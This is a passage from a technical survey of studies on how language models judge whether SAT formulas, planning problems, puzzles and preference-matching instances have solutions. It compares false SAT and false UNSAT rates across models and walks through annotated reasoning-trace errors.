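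The last column shows how a token limit can distort a score. The two Phi models had half the token budget of the others and often ran out, and Es-sebbani and colleagues counted those unfinished replies as wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was 32% accurate by that count and 61% accurate among the replies that reached a verdict, though these came mostly from the shorter formulas. The 61% figure is more relevant to a user who would rerun a truncated reply, and the 32% figure to a user with a fixed budget.

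The study's SAT formulas show that a model can give the correct verdict without finding a valid assignment. On one family with 200 clauses, Llama-3.3 70B answered SAT 98.3% of the time, but none of its assignments worked. GPT-OSS 120B gave the right verdict on 73.3% of the same prompts and a valid assignment on 23.3%. Comparing these figures with the UNSAT results is risky because the SAT formulas come from different generators and have a different structure, a problem the matched pairs were designed to avoid. The samples are also small, since each accuracy figure is based on ten formulas, and six wordings of the same formula are not independent tests.

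In an August 2026 test, Sourav and Balwani found that an older model, Llama3-70B, erred in the same direction. At what they call frontier levels of complexity, it correctly identified 15.9% of the UNSAT formulas and called 80.0% SAT. It made false SAT claims more often when prompts put pressure on it.

### Hard for a solver, hard for a model?

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested whether the effort a solver needs on a formula indicates how likely a model is to fail on it. The test used formulas that look alike but differ greatly in how hard they are for a solver.

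The formulas, named after Grigori Tseitin, come from networks of points and links. Each link is a variable, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. In a triangle with links *x*, *y* and *z* where every point requires an odd number, exactly one of *x* and *y* must be true, exactly one of *y* and *z*, and exactly one of *z* and *x*. Adding up the true links at all three points counts each true link twice, so the total is even. But the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so no assignment works. The same argument applies to a network of any size if an odd number of its points require an odd number of true links.

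Resolution cannot count this way, so the shape of the network matters to a solver. If the network looks like a ladder, a short resolution proof exists, because the proof can work along the ladder a few links at a time. If it is an expander, where every part of the network has many links to the rest, the shortest resolution proof is exponentially long. Verma kept the prompt, the verdict and the maximum clause length the same for ladders and expanders, and made the number of variables and the ratio of clauses to variables nearly equal. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose typically ran into 5,550 dead ends on an expander and 117 on a ladder.

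Three models answered 60 formulas from each of four families, plus three pigeonhole formulas.

| Family | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAT, ratio about 3 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Ladder, UNSAT, short proofs | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander, UNSAT, long proofs | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Random UNSAT, ratio about 6 | 27% | 0% | 2% |

The models and solvers did not always find the same formulas hard. Solvers find ladders easier than expanders, and two of the three models also did better on ladders, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. The solver found the random UNSAT formulas easiest of the UNSAT families, yet the models did very badly on them. Llama 4 got every random SAT formula right and every random UNSAT formula wrong, as if it answered SAT whenever a formula looked random. It therefore made no use of the number of clauses,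 although the UNSAT formulas had twice as many per variable. Mistral scored 38% on SAT formulas mostly because it gave no verdict on 58% of them.

The large gap in solver effort between expanders and ladders appears at around 60 variables, but Verma tested the models at 12 to 30 because their accuracy on larger formulas was close to the floor. At 12 to 24 variables, expanders took the solver only three to four times as much effort as ladders. Solver effort did not correctly predict which of these small formulas were harder for the models, but a much larger gap in effort might still have an effect.

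Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, argue the opposite, that proof length helps explain why models fail on UNSAT formulas. According to Verma, they found that Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses differed substantially in difficulty for models depending on the kind of network they were built from. But the number of variables and the length of the text also varied, and either could have caused the difference. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which tests models on writing formal proofs, suggests a third explanation. It lists Tseitin formulas among the core weaknesses of current models and attributes this to models lacking a reliable way to track odd and even totals across a whole formula. That fits the low scores on both the ladder and the expander, since the counting argument is equally short for each.

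A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how a formula is written, even when the logic is the same. Verma took five pigeonhole formulas in their standard layout and made 15 new versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable or the length of its shortest resolution proof. Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only 6.7% of the new ones, so it had evidently relied on the familiar layout. Llama 4 got all five standard versions wrong and 6.7% of the new ones right.

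Recognising a layout can also lead a model to call a satisfiable formula UNSAT. Verma wrote satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 called 9 of 48 of these UNSAT, compared with 1 of 48 random satisfiable formulas of the same size and ratio. For Llama 4 the difference was only one formula, so this error may be specific to Llama 3.3.

Wording has similar effects in other tests. When Es-sebbani and colleagues had a language model rewrite each clause as a short passage from a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy dropped by about 25 percentage points, although the logic stayed the same. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggle to transfer their skill from familiar mathematical notation to stories or machine formats. Tests on neatly listed clauses therefore probably underestimate how many mistakes a user will see when describing a timetable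 in ordinary prose.

Verma also measured how much text a reasoning model writes before it answers. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, Nemotron 3 Ultra got every random SAT formula right. On the random UNSAT formulas, all 28 replies that contained a verdict had used up the budget. The accuracy was 3.6%, so in nearly all of those replies the model falsely claimed SAT instead of abstaining.

GPT-OSS 120B gave no readable verdict on 189 of Verma's 243 formulas, so Verma left it out of the main results. The same model gave a readable verdict on all 420 UNSAT prompts in the 2-SAT study, which used easier formulas, a different prompt and a budget of 32,768 tokens.

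## Tests on puzzles, plans and matching problems

In the formula tests, most models claimed to solve impossible problems far more often than they called solvable ones impossible. The pattern was the same in early planning tests. But as reasoning models got better at recognising impossible problems, some also began to call solvable ones impossible.

### Plans that cannot work

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a goal. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) used it to test o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had launched with the claim that it could identify unsolvable problems. The researchers took 100 problems with three to five blocks and made each one impossible by adding a requirement to its goal. For example, no arrangement can have both block A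 and block C directly on block B. The problems are tiny, since five blocks can form only 501 different sets of stacks.

The researchers also used a disguised version that replaced the ordinary names with random strings but kept the same logic. They then counted how many of 600 solvable problems o1-preview called unsolvable.

| Version | Unsolvable: recognised | Unsolvable: empty plan | Unsolvable: full plan | Solvable: called unsolvable |
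|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27% | 19% | 54% | 0% |
| Disguised | 16% | 5% | 79% | 11.5% |

An empty plan counts as a mistake because it is correct only when the goal already holds. On the plain version, o1-preview missed most of the unsolvable problems, but it was right every time it called a problem unsolvable. On the disguised version, it called about 69 of the 600 solvable problems unsolvable, and only 16 of the 100 unsolvable ones, so about four in five of its "unsolvable" answers were wrong. If there had been equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems, 58% of those answers would have been right.

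The group first published these rates in September 2024, about a week after the model's release, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). Earlier models had scored roughly zero on both measures, and they made no false UNSAT claims only because they hardly ever called a problem unsolvable. o1-preview made its false claims on the disguised problems, where it also struggled to plan. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems but, in a slightly different prompt format, only 37.3% of the disguised ones.

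A model can also overlook an impossibility because the problem resembles a familiar one. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple puzzles, many of them for children, that people had changed slightly so that the usual method no longer worked. Thirty-four of the altered puzzles have no solution. One, for example, asks the solver to find the odd ball out with an inaccurate balance. Many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised fewer than 10% of these 34 as unsolvable. The puzzles are more like trick questions than search problems, and a language model graded the answers, so the result is only loosely comparable with the others here.

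### Half-finished puzzles

*FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if a partly filled puzzle can still be completed. In one of its Sudokus, writing a 1 in the third cell of row eight breaks no rule. But it leaves only a 4 for the cell below, and row nine already has a 4, so the puzzle can't be completed. To answer correctly, a model has to look ahead as well as check the digits already in place.

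The researchers labelled each position by searching through all the possible moves. In their prompts, they told the models not to use programming and showed them one next move known to fail. Besides Sudoku, the test covered graph colouring, the game of 24 (combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24) and grid puzzles, in which a table has to fit a list of clues.

Chen and colleagues report precision, the share of "unsolvable" claims that were right. On Sudoku, precision was 86.7% for o1 and 64.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google. Half of the Sudoku positions were solvable, so a model that always answered "unsolvable" would have had a precision of 50%.

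Precision and the detection rate together give the false-UNSAT rate. On Sudoku, o1 detected 183 of the 250 unsolvable positions. If those were 86.7% of its "unsolvable" claims, it made about 211 claims, and about 28 of them were wrong, which gives a false-UNSAT rate of 11% on the 250 solvable positions. The same calculation works for the other models and puzzles. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false-UNSAT rate.

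| Puzzle | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 73% / 11% | 87% / 48% | 6% / 2% |
| Graph colouring | 93% / 4% | 97% / 12% | 45% / 33% |
| Game of 24 | 96% / 1% | 95% / 2% | 96% / 30% |
| Grid puzzles | 94% / 33% | 92% / 22% | 48% / 28% |

The grid puzzles show how misleading precision can be. On these, o1 had a precision of 92.5%, higher than on Sudoku, yet it wrongly rejected a third of the solvable positions. Its precision was still high because 406 of the 500 positions were unsolvable, so even a model that always answered "unsolvable" would have had a precision of 81%.

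Chen and colleagues conclude that models without long reasoning are too optimistic when a puzzle exceeds their abilities. GPT-4o fits this pattern on Sudoku, where it called almost every puzzle solvable, but not on the game of 24 or graph colouring. It rejected 30% of the solvable positions in the game of 24. In graph colouring, it rejected a third of the solvable instances and missed more than half of the unsolvable ones. The same model can lean towards opposite errors on different puzzles, so a false-UNSAT rate measured on one puzzle is a poor guide to the rate on another.

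### Puzzles made unsolvable on purpose

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built a larger collection called UnsolvableQA, partly to train models to report that no solution exists. Its test set has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems. For most of the puzzles, a program made the unsolvable version and an exact method confirmed it:

- For the game of 24, a program tried every expression with exact fractions and kept the sets of numbers for which all of them failed.
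- A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point once, and a Hamiltonian path is the same trip without the return. The researchers removed essential links or split the network into pieces, and a SAT solver checked the result.
- In Hitori, the player shades cells of a number grid so that no unshaded number repeats in a row or column, no two shaded cells touch, and the unshaded cells stay connected. The researchers added conflicting numbers and used a constraint solver.
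- In a maze, they blocked a junction that every route passes through, and a search confirmed that the exit was out of reach.

The collection also contains altered competition mathematics problems, but language models did most of the checking on those, so the problems' labels are less certain. The scores below exclude these problems. Each cell gives the share of solvable puzzles solved, then the share of unsolvable puzzles flagged as unsolvable.

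| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3.2-R | GPT-5.1-Low | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 98% / 77.5% | 14% / 50% | 94% / 94% |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 83.5% / 94% | 8.3% / 82% | 100% / 98% |
| Hamiltonian path | 84% / 96% | 50% / 86% | 100% / 90% |
| Hitori | 70% / 86% | 6% / 12% | 98% / 100% |
| Easy mazes | 100% / 98.9% | 95% / 100% | 99% / 94.6% |
| Hard mazes | 98% / 98% | 86% / 94% | 96% / 91% |

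Gemini 3 did very well. Solving a puzzle rules out calling it unsolvable, so its scores imply a false-UNSAT rate of zero on both kinds of Hamiltonian puzzle and at most 6% on the others. If solvable and unsolvable puzzles were equally common, at least 94% of its "unsolvable" verdicts would be right in every row of the table.

The scores for GPT-5.1-Low are much harder to interpret. On Hamiltonian cycles, it solved 8.3% of the solvable cases and correctly called 82% of the unsolvable ones unsolvable. It may have called nearly every network unsolvable, or recognised the impossible ones and proposed invalid routes for the rest. It said a problem was beyond its abilities only about 2% of the time, so explicit refusals don't explain the failures. Its false-UNSAT rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 92%.

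The Hitori results are evidence against a general habit of answering "unsolvable". GPT-5.1-Low did just as badly on the solvable Hitori puzzles, solving 6%, but it flagged only 12% of the unsolvable ones. The way Peng and colleagues built the networks could also explain the 82%. If a network is in two pieces, or one of its points has a single link, no round trip exists, and a model can detect this without searching.

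A separate test on the 8-puzzle, where the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board, shows how a model can be good at detecting impossibility and bad at finding solutions without making false UNSAT claims. Half of all arrangements can never reach the goal. A model can identify them by counting the pairs of tiles that are out of order and checking whether the total is odd, but finding the moves for a solvable arrangement requires a search. GPT-5.1-Low flagged 98% of the unsolvable arrangements and solved 28.9% of the solvable ones, while Gemini 3 flagged 97% and solved 43.6%. These scores would fit a model that counted correctly but failed to find the right moves, though they don't prove that this happened.

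### Matchings that may not exist

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) gives much better evidence on false UNSAT claims, because it tested models on matched sets of SAT and UNSAT instances and recorded how often they returned no solution for each set. One of its problems is to match two groups when some preferences are tied.

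Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, need posts at two hospitals, North and South. A doctor and a hospital form a blocking pair if they are not matched with each other but each likes the other at least as much as its current partner. A matching without blocking pairs is called super-stable. If all four are indifferent, both complete matchings fail:

| Matching | One blocking pair |
|---|---|
| Ana with North, Ben with South | Ana and South |
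| Ana with South, Ben with North | Ana and North |

Leaving a post empty doesn't help, because an unmatched doctor and an unmatched hospital would both rather be matched to each other, so the instance is UNSAT. But if Ana and North strictly prefer each other, the first matching becomes super-stable, because every other pair includes either Ana or North, and neither would switch. Without ties, a stable matching always exists.

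Hosseini and colleagues used two other problems of this kind. One requires strong stability, a weaker condition under which a pair blocks only if at least one of the two would be strictly better off. The other involves people who each own a house and may trade. An allocation is in the strict core if no group could trade its own houses and make some member better off than under that allocation without making any member worse off.

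All three problems have fast algorithms that find a solution or establish that none exists, so worst-case hardness does not explain a wrong verdict. Trying every candidate, however, soon becomes impractical. With 10 agents on each side there are about 3.6 million complete matchings, and with 30 there are about 2.7 × 10^32.

The researchers tested these two sizes, with 30 SAT and 30 UNSAT instances for each problem and size. They compared their grading programs with a brute-force solver on 1,800 smaller instances and found no disagreement. The four models all date from 2025. They answered without code, which raised scores considerably in a separate run. The standard prompt told them to return an empty answer if no solution existed. These are the results for super-stable matchings with that prompt:

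| Model | Agents per side | SAT: valid matching | SAT: no usable matching | UNSAT: "no solution" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 87% | 3% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 23% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10 | 3% | 80% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0% | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30 | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 0% | 43% | 53% |

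The fourth column is an upper limit on the false-UNSAT rate, because it includes malformed answers as well as empty ones. Replies missing from the SAT columns were invalid matchings or timeouts.

At size 10, GPT-5.2 could tell SAT instances from UNSAT ones. It correctly answered "no solution" on 20 of the 30 UNSAT instances and ran out of time on nine more. It failed to return a usable matching on only one SAT instance, so at most one of its "no solution" answers was wrong. At size 30, its detection rate rose to 97%, but it also failed to return a usable matching on 93% of the SAT instances. With 30 instances of each kind, that gap is a single instance. If nearly all of those failures were empty answers, a "no solution" answer at this size was about as likely to be wrong as right.

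### What offering a "no solution" answer does

In a second version of the prompt, the researchers left out the sentence about returning an empty answer. The table below shows some of the clearest differences. Each cell gives the result without the sentence, then with it.

| Model and problem | SAT: valid solution | SAT: no usable solution | UNSAT: counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strong stability, 10 | 90% → 70% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 70% |
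| Gemini 2.5 Pro, super-stability, 10 | 33% → 23% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 73% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, strong stability, 10 | 37% → 23% | 20% → 67% | 63% → 87% |
| GPT-5.2, strong stability, 30 | 40% → 23% | 0% → 40% | 30% → 57% |
| GPT-5.2, strict core, 10 | 77% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 20% → 80% |

In the first four rows, the sentence raised detection but also made models give up on more SAT instances. Accuracy alone understates the harm. In the second row, for example, Gemini's share of valid matchings fell by only ten points, but it now gave no matching on up to 60% of the SAT instances. In most of those cases it had previously given an invalid matching, which a user could at least have checked.

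The strict core in the last row is an exception, since GPT-5.2 did better on both kinds of instance when the prompt offered the empty answer. Offering that answer doesn't necessarily hurt performance when a model can solve the problem.

When the prompt didn't mention that a solution might not exist, the researchers counted any finished reply to an UNSAT instance as correct if it didn't contain a properly formed matching or allocation. A correct score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised the instance as UNSAT. The researchers examined GPT-5.2's replies to the 180 UNSAT instances under this prompt and found no explicit claim that an instance was unsolvable. GPT-5.2 apparently didn't volunteer an UNSAT verdict even at size 10, where it could often recognise UNSAT instances once the prompt mentioned the possibility.

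The prompt also gave models no way to abstain. A model that found no valid matching could only submit a bad one or return the answer reserved for impossible instances. Some of the apparent false UNSAT claims may therefore be abstentions, and a third option would have distinguished these from actual claims that no solution exists.

The errors changed when models only had to choose from a few ready-made candidates, with "none of the above" as the last option. No model chose that option when one of the candidates was valid, so the presence of a "no solution" option can't by itself explain why the models made so many false UNSAT claims when they had to find a matching themselves. When no candidate was valid, GPT-5.2, Gemini and GPT-OSS chose "none of the above" 56% to 61% of the time, and Claude chose it 3% of the time. Their wrong choices were mostly candidates that met a weaker requirement,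 such as a strongly stable matching in place of a super-stable one.

### Giving up when the problem looks hard

Hosseini and colleagues argue that a model's "no solution" answers depend more on how hard the problem appears to the model than on whether a solution exists. The results of GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS at size 30 support this claim. Each cell gives the share of UNSAT instances that the model called unsolvable, then the share of SAT instances for which it returned no usable solution.

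| Problem, size 30 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 0% / 0% | 13% / 17% |
| Strong stability | 57% / 40% | 97% / 97% |
| Super-stability | 97% / 93% | 97% / 100% |

The figures vary greatly between problems but little between SAT and UNSAT instances of the same problem. GPT-5.2 made opposite errors on two problems of the same size. On the strict core, it never reported that no allocation existed and offered a wrong one instead, while on super-stability it almost always returned no matching. Size also mattered, with Claude returning no usable super-stable matching on 13% of the small SAT instances and 43% of the large ones.

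This pattern could reflect difficulty, but it could also arise if models roughly estimate how often solutions exist. Every super-stable matching is also strongly stable, so super-stable matchings are rarer, and ties make them rarer still in large random instances. A model making such an estimate would say "no solution" more often for super-stability and for larger sizes. In either case, its answer would depend on the type of problem and not on the particular instance, so it would not be a reliable verdict on that instance.

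GPT-5.2 often explained its UNSAT verdicts with a chain of forced pairs that ended in a contradiction. For super-stability, the number of correct verdicts rose from 20 of 30 at size 10 to 29 of 30 at size 30. The authors interpret this more favourably, suggesting that the extra constraints in a larger instance make such a chain easier to spot. They note that all 49 verdicts were correct, but every one of those instances was UNSAT, so an UNSAT verdict could not have been wrong. If larger instances made contradictions easier to recognise, GPT-5.2 should not have failed to produce a usable matching on 28 of the 30 SAT instances of size 30.

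Chance variation in the models' output is unlikely to be the cause. When the researchers reran 40 of the small instances on Claude and GPT-OSS at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, each model recognised UNSAT instances at the same rate as before.

### Why feedback did not help

The researchers also gave two models up to three attempts at each instance, with feedback after every mistake. They tested each model at the smallest size where it had begun to fail, which was 10 for GPT-OSS and 30 for GPT-5.2. For a wrong housing allocation, a program listed groups that could do better by trading among themselves, and for a wrong matching, it listed blocking pairs.

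This worked well for the housing problem, where both models usually began with a complete but incorrect allocation. It hardly worked for super-stable matchings, because both models tended to answer "no solution" on the first attempt. With no proposed matching to check, the program had no blocking pairs to list, so on a SAT instance it could only report that a valid matching existed and prompt the model to try again. Even then, the models seldom found the matching.

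A user would rarely be able to send that message, because they would need a known solution or an exact solver to tell that a matching exists. If the model returns a wrong matching, the user can find the blocking pairs by comparing the preference lists and send those back to the model.

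## How the written reasoning goes wrong

Accuracy figures show how often a model gives the wrong verdict, but not where its reasoning fails. To find that out, researchers read reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers.

A model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Sourav and Balwani point to earlier experiments in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, or wrote plausible justifications for conclusions they had reached another way. A mistake in the written reasoning therefore shows that the argument fails, but the mistake may not have caused the wrong verdict.

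Whether the argument holds often matters more to a user than how the model arrived at its answer. If the model goes through every case and finds a real contradiction in each, the formula is UNSAT. A bad argument is less informative, because the verdict may still be correct.

### Checking candidates when the formula needs a proof

In an August 2026 study, Sourav and Balwani examined how traces were organised, without treating them as accurate reports. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B, all open models. For each model, they chose difficulty levels at which it got between 30% and 90% of answers right, so that they could compare good and bad traces. A program labelled each sentence by its function, such as proposing an assignment, checking a clause or searching for a contradiction.

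At these levels, Llama3-70B's accuracy was 0.526 on SAT formulas and 0.159 on UNSAT ones, even though a correct answer on a SAT formula also required a valid assignment. The two Qwen models got nearly all of the UNSAT formulas right, so not all language models have this weakness.

Traces that ended in a false SAT claim contained fewer sentences searching for contradictions and more checking a proposed assignment. On the four-clause formula from the first section, a model might set *a* and *b* to true, confirm the first three clauses, and answer SAT even though the fourth fails.

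Much of this difference may lie in how the traces end rather than in how the models searched. The researchers measured how well the sentence patterns separated false SAT claims from correct UNSAT verdicts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed features tied directly to the answer, the scores for the three Llama and OLMo models were between 0.795 and 0.905. When they used only the sentences before the answer, the scores fell to between 0.507 and 0.570.

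Wrong traces from Llama3-8B were about half as long as correct ones from Qwen3-14B on the same SAT formulas and more repetitive, although they mentioned about as many of the clauses. Length partly reflects each model's style, since the wrong Llama3-8B traces were longer than correct ones from Llama3-70B. The comparison also groups false UNSAT claims with invalid assignments, so it doesn't show whether traces with one error differ from traces with the other.

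### A prompt that asks for a proof

If Llama3-70B was using the wrong procedure, asking for a different one might help. Sourav and Balwani reran UNSAT formulas on which it had mostly claimed SAT, using two prompts. One warned that the previous answer might be incorrect and asked for another careful attempt. The other told the model that it had claimed SAT, that the formula might be UNSAT, and that it should look for a proof:

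1. Pick a variable, or a few, and split into cases.
2. In each case, work out which other values the clauses force.
3. Look for a clause that can no longer be true.
4. Answer SAT only with a complete assignment that passes every clause, and UNSAT if every case ends in a contradiction.

| Prompt | Accuracy | False SAT claims corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | |
| Plain retry | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
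| Proof search | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 formulas, of which the model originally got eight right. If so, on the plain retry the model corrected six wrong answers but no longer got any of the original eight right.

The improvement is large, but some of it may come from longer instructions, because the prompts differed in length and detail as well as strategy. The researchers also used a solver's results to choose which answers to rerun, and a user without a solver would not know which ones to choose.

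A more serious problem is that every rerun formula was UNSAT. A model that always answered UNSAT would have scored 100%, and the result does not show whether the prompt also produces false UNSAT claims on SAT formulas. In the matching tests, one sentence offering a "no solution" answer increased both correct and false claims that no solution existed. The researchers did not check whether the model's arguments were valid proofs. The share of sentences devoted to searching for a contradiction rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, but the prompt had asked for that search. The proof-search prompt also has no instruction for searches the model can't finish, when it should abstain.

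### One false UNSAT claim, step by step

Hazra and colleagues published an annotated trace in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, calls a satisfiable formula UNSAT. The formula has ten variables, x1 to x10, and 30 clauses. Setting x7 to true and the other nine variables to false satisfies every clause.

R1 searched much like a backtracking solver. Early on, it set x7 to true and x9 and x10 to false, which matches this solution.

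R1 had set x3 to true while x6 was true. When it then backtracked and made x6 false, x3 should have become undecided again, but R1 still treated it as true. It concluded from the clause (not x2 or not x7 or not x3) that x2 must be false. This mistake happened to do no harm because the formula also contains (x3 or not x2 or not x7), and together the two clauses make x2 false whenever x7 is true.

A later mistake mattered more because it led to a false contradiction in the branch that contained the solution. R1 went back to the point where it had set x7, x9 and x10, and tried making x4 and x5 false. It then read the clause (not x10 or x5 or x4) as requiring x5 to be true, although the clause was already satisfied because x10 was false. Another clause, (x4 or not x7 or not x5), does require x5 to be false here, so it conflicted with the requirement R1 had misread.

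R1 then tried x10 = true but left parts of the search unexplored. It wrote that "every path I try leads to a contradiction" and that the formula "may be unsatisfiable". That caution was justified, but R1 still gave UNSAT as its final answer.

GPT-4o made a simpler mistake on the same formula. It worked through the clauses in order, assigning values as it went, until it reached a clause that its earlier choices had made false. It then concluded that no satisfying assignment was possible, without reconsidering any of those choices.

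The same mistake is easy to reproduce on the first three clauses of the four-clause formula:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b)

As in the solver's run, setting *a* to false makes the first two clauses conflict. This rules out only *a* = false, so a model that answers UNSAT at this point has overlooked the solution *a* = *b* = true. If the fourth clause were added, the same incomplete argument would lead to the correct answer.

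R1 also made the opposite error when the researchers presented an UNSAT formula as a menu, returning an order that supposedly suited everyone. Its search was less organised on menus than on clauses. In some traces it also overlooked part of the formula, in one case considering only 47 of 48 clauses. If a model's assignment violates only the clause it left out, the model will wrongly claim that the formula is SAT.

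### Links and facts that models overlook

A model can also reason correctly from an incomplete reading of the problem. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of one-way links in a network and asked them to find a route between two points. A route always existed, so "no path" was always a false UNSAT claim.

The researchers read 20 traces in which R1 gave this answer on large networks. In 15 of them, it missed a necessary link partway along the route. In one of these, it looked for the link and wrongly concluded that it was not on the list. In the other five traces, R1 noticed only one of the two links leaving the starting point. From there, it usually followed the wrong branch correctly to a dead end, so the later steps looked sound.

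Much of the difficulty seems to come from searching through a long, jumbled list. When the network was a single chain, models did worse as the chain grew longer, but they were nearly perfect when the links appeared in the order of travel.

Newer models make similar mistakes. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight models lists of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. For each list, they wrote one provable statement, then altered a single fact to make an unprovable version of the problem. Only one rule led to each conclusion, so there were no alternative routes to search. To justify the answer "unprovable", a model only had to name the missing fact, which anyone could check by searching the text.

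Most models did little better than chance once proofs were more than ten steps deep. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed. At depth 22, where the problems were about 62,000 tokens long, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised 91 of the 100 unprovable statements but also called 97 of the 100 provable ones unprovable, so its "unprovable" answers were right only 48% of the time. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems in half a second.

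The false verdicts typically claimed that a fact was missing or a condition unmet when it wasn't. Even correct verdicts often came with a bad reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the fact that was really missing in only 11% of its traces for correct "unprovable" verdicts. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, did so in 34 of 84. In another 21, it blamed facts that were provable, and in the rest it gave a vague reason or none. GPT-5.5 itself classified these explanations, though the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. OpenAI reveals only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the full traces may have contained better arguments.

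Accuracy falls with the depth of the proof as well as the length of the input. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the input at about 2,600 tokens, the average accuracy of four open models still fell from 86% for statements listed as facts to 68% for proofs ten steps deep.

### Rules of thumb and unfinished searches

Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to explain its method briefly after each answer to a housing or matching problem. These explanations are self-reports, so the method GPT-5.2 described may differ from the one it used.

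For the housing problem, the model described a standard procedure in which everyone points to the owner of their favourite house, people in a closed loop trade houses, and the others start again. If someone has several equal favourites, the result depends on which one they point to. With 10 people, half of the replies on SAT instances broke ties in a way that allowed longer loops to close, and 29 of these 30 allocations were correct. With 30 people, half of the replies gave the same result as always choosing the first favourite listed, and none of those was correct. This shortcut produced invalid solutions, not false UNSAT claims.

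For strongly stable matchings, GPT-5.2 typically started with a rough solution and repaired one blocking pair at a time. With 30 agents on each side, each repair tended to create another blocking pair. For the stricter super-stable matchings, it usually named a suitable algorithm and stated the outcome without showing the steps. It may never have carried out the algorithm, although a brief explanation would probably omit the steps anyway.

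Its best arguments for impossibility were much more convincing. In one housing problem, it ruled out every allocation in two short steps that a reader can check. Any allocation would fail unless agent 8 received house 2, because a group including agent 8 could otherwise trade to its advantage. Agent 4 also needed house 2 for the same reason, and the house can't go to both.

Another part of the study gives clearer evidence of searches that stop too early. The models were given 150 comparisons between pairs of items and had to decide which of two items a person preferred. A chain of comparisons can settle this, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If no chain connects the items, the preference is unknown.

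| Model | Correct when a chain existed | Correct when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |

According to Hosseini and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS failed because they concluded that the items couldn't be compared before finishing the search. Claude made the opposite error. When no chain existed, it named a preferred item or rejected the question as badly specified.

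Sometimes a model writes that it cannot solve a problem but still returns a verdict. In one reply that Hazra and colleagues reproduce, a model wrote that it could not determine the answer by hand without a solver. It then returned an empty assignment, which the prompt had reserved for formulas with no solution. The prompt gave the model no way to abstain, so the empty assignment may have meant only that the model had not found a solution.

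The verdict was nevertheless correct. The formula has ten variables and 49 clauses, but three cases are enough to prove it UNSAT:

| Case | Values that follow | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| x9 true | x8, x5, x4 and x7 true | (not x5 or not x7 or not x4) |
| x9 false, x4 true | x8 and x1 true | (x9 or not x1 or not x8) |
| x9 false, x4 false | x3 false, x1 true, x8 false, x10 true | (x8 or not x10 or not x1) |

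A test that scored only the verdict would mark this reply correct, even though the model missed a proof of a few lines and wrote that it could not solve the problem.

### Which mistakes cause the wrong verdict

The failures differ in the error they produce and in how directly researchers have seen them. The table labels a mistake "observed" if it appears in a model's text and "inferred" if researchers deduced it from answers or sentence labels.

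| Failure | Basis | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a partial search as complete | observed in R1 and GPT-4o, inferred for GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS | false UNSAT claim |
| Drawing a contradiction from a mistaken state | observed in R1 | false UNSAT claim |
| Overlooking a link or fact | observed in R1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 | false UNSAT claim |
| Overlooking a clause | observed in R1 | invalid witness or false SAT claim |
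| Treating difficulty as evidence of impossibility | observed in one reply, inferred from results on matching problems | false UNSAT claim |
| Checking candidates in place of a proof | inferred from sentence labels for Llama and OLMo models | false SAT claim |

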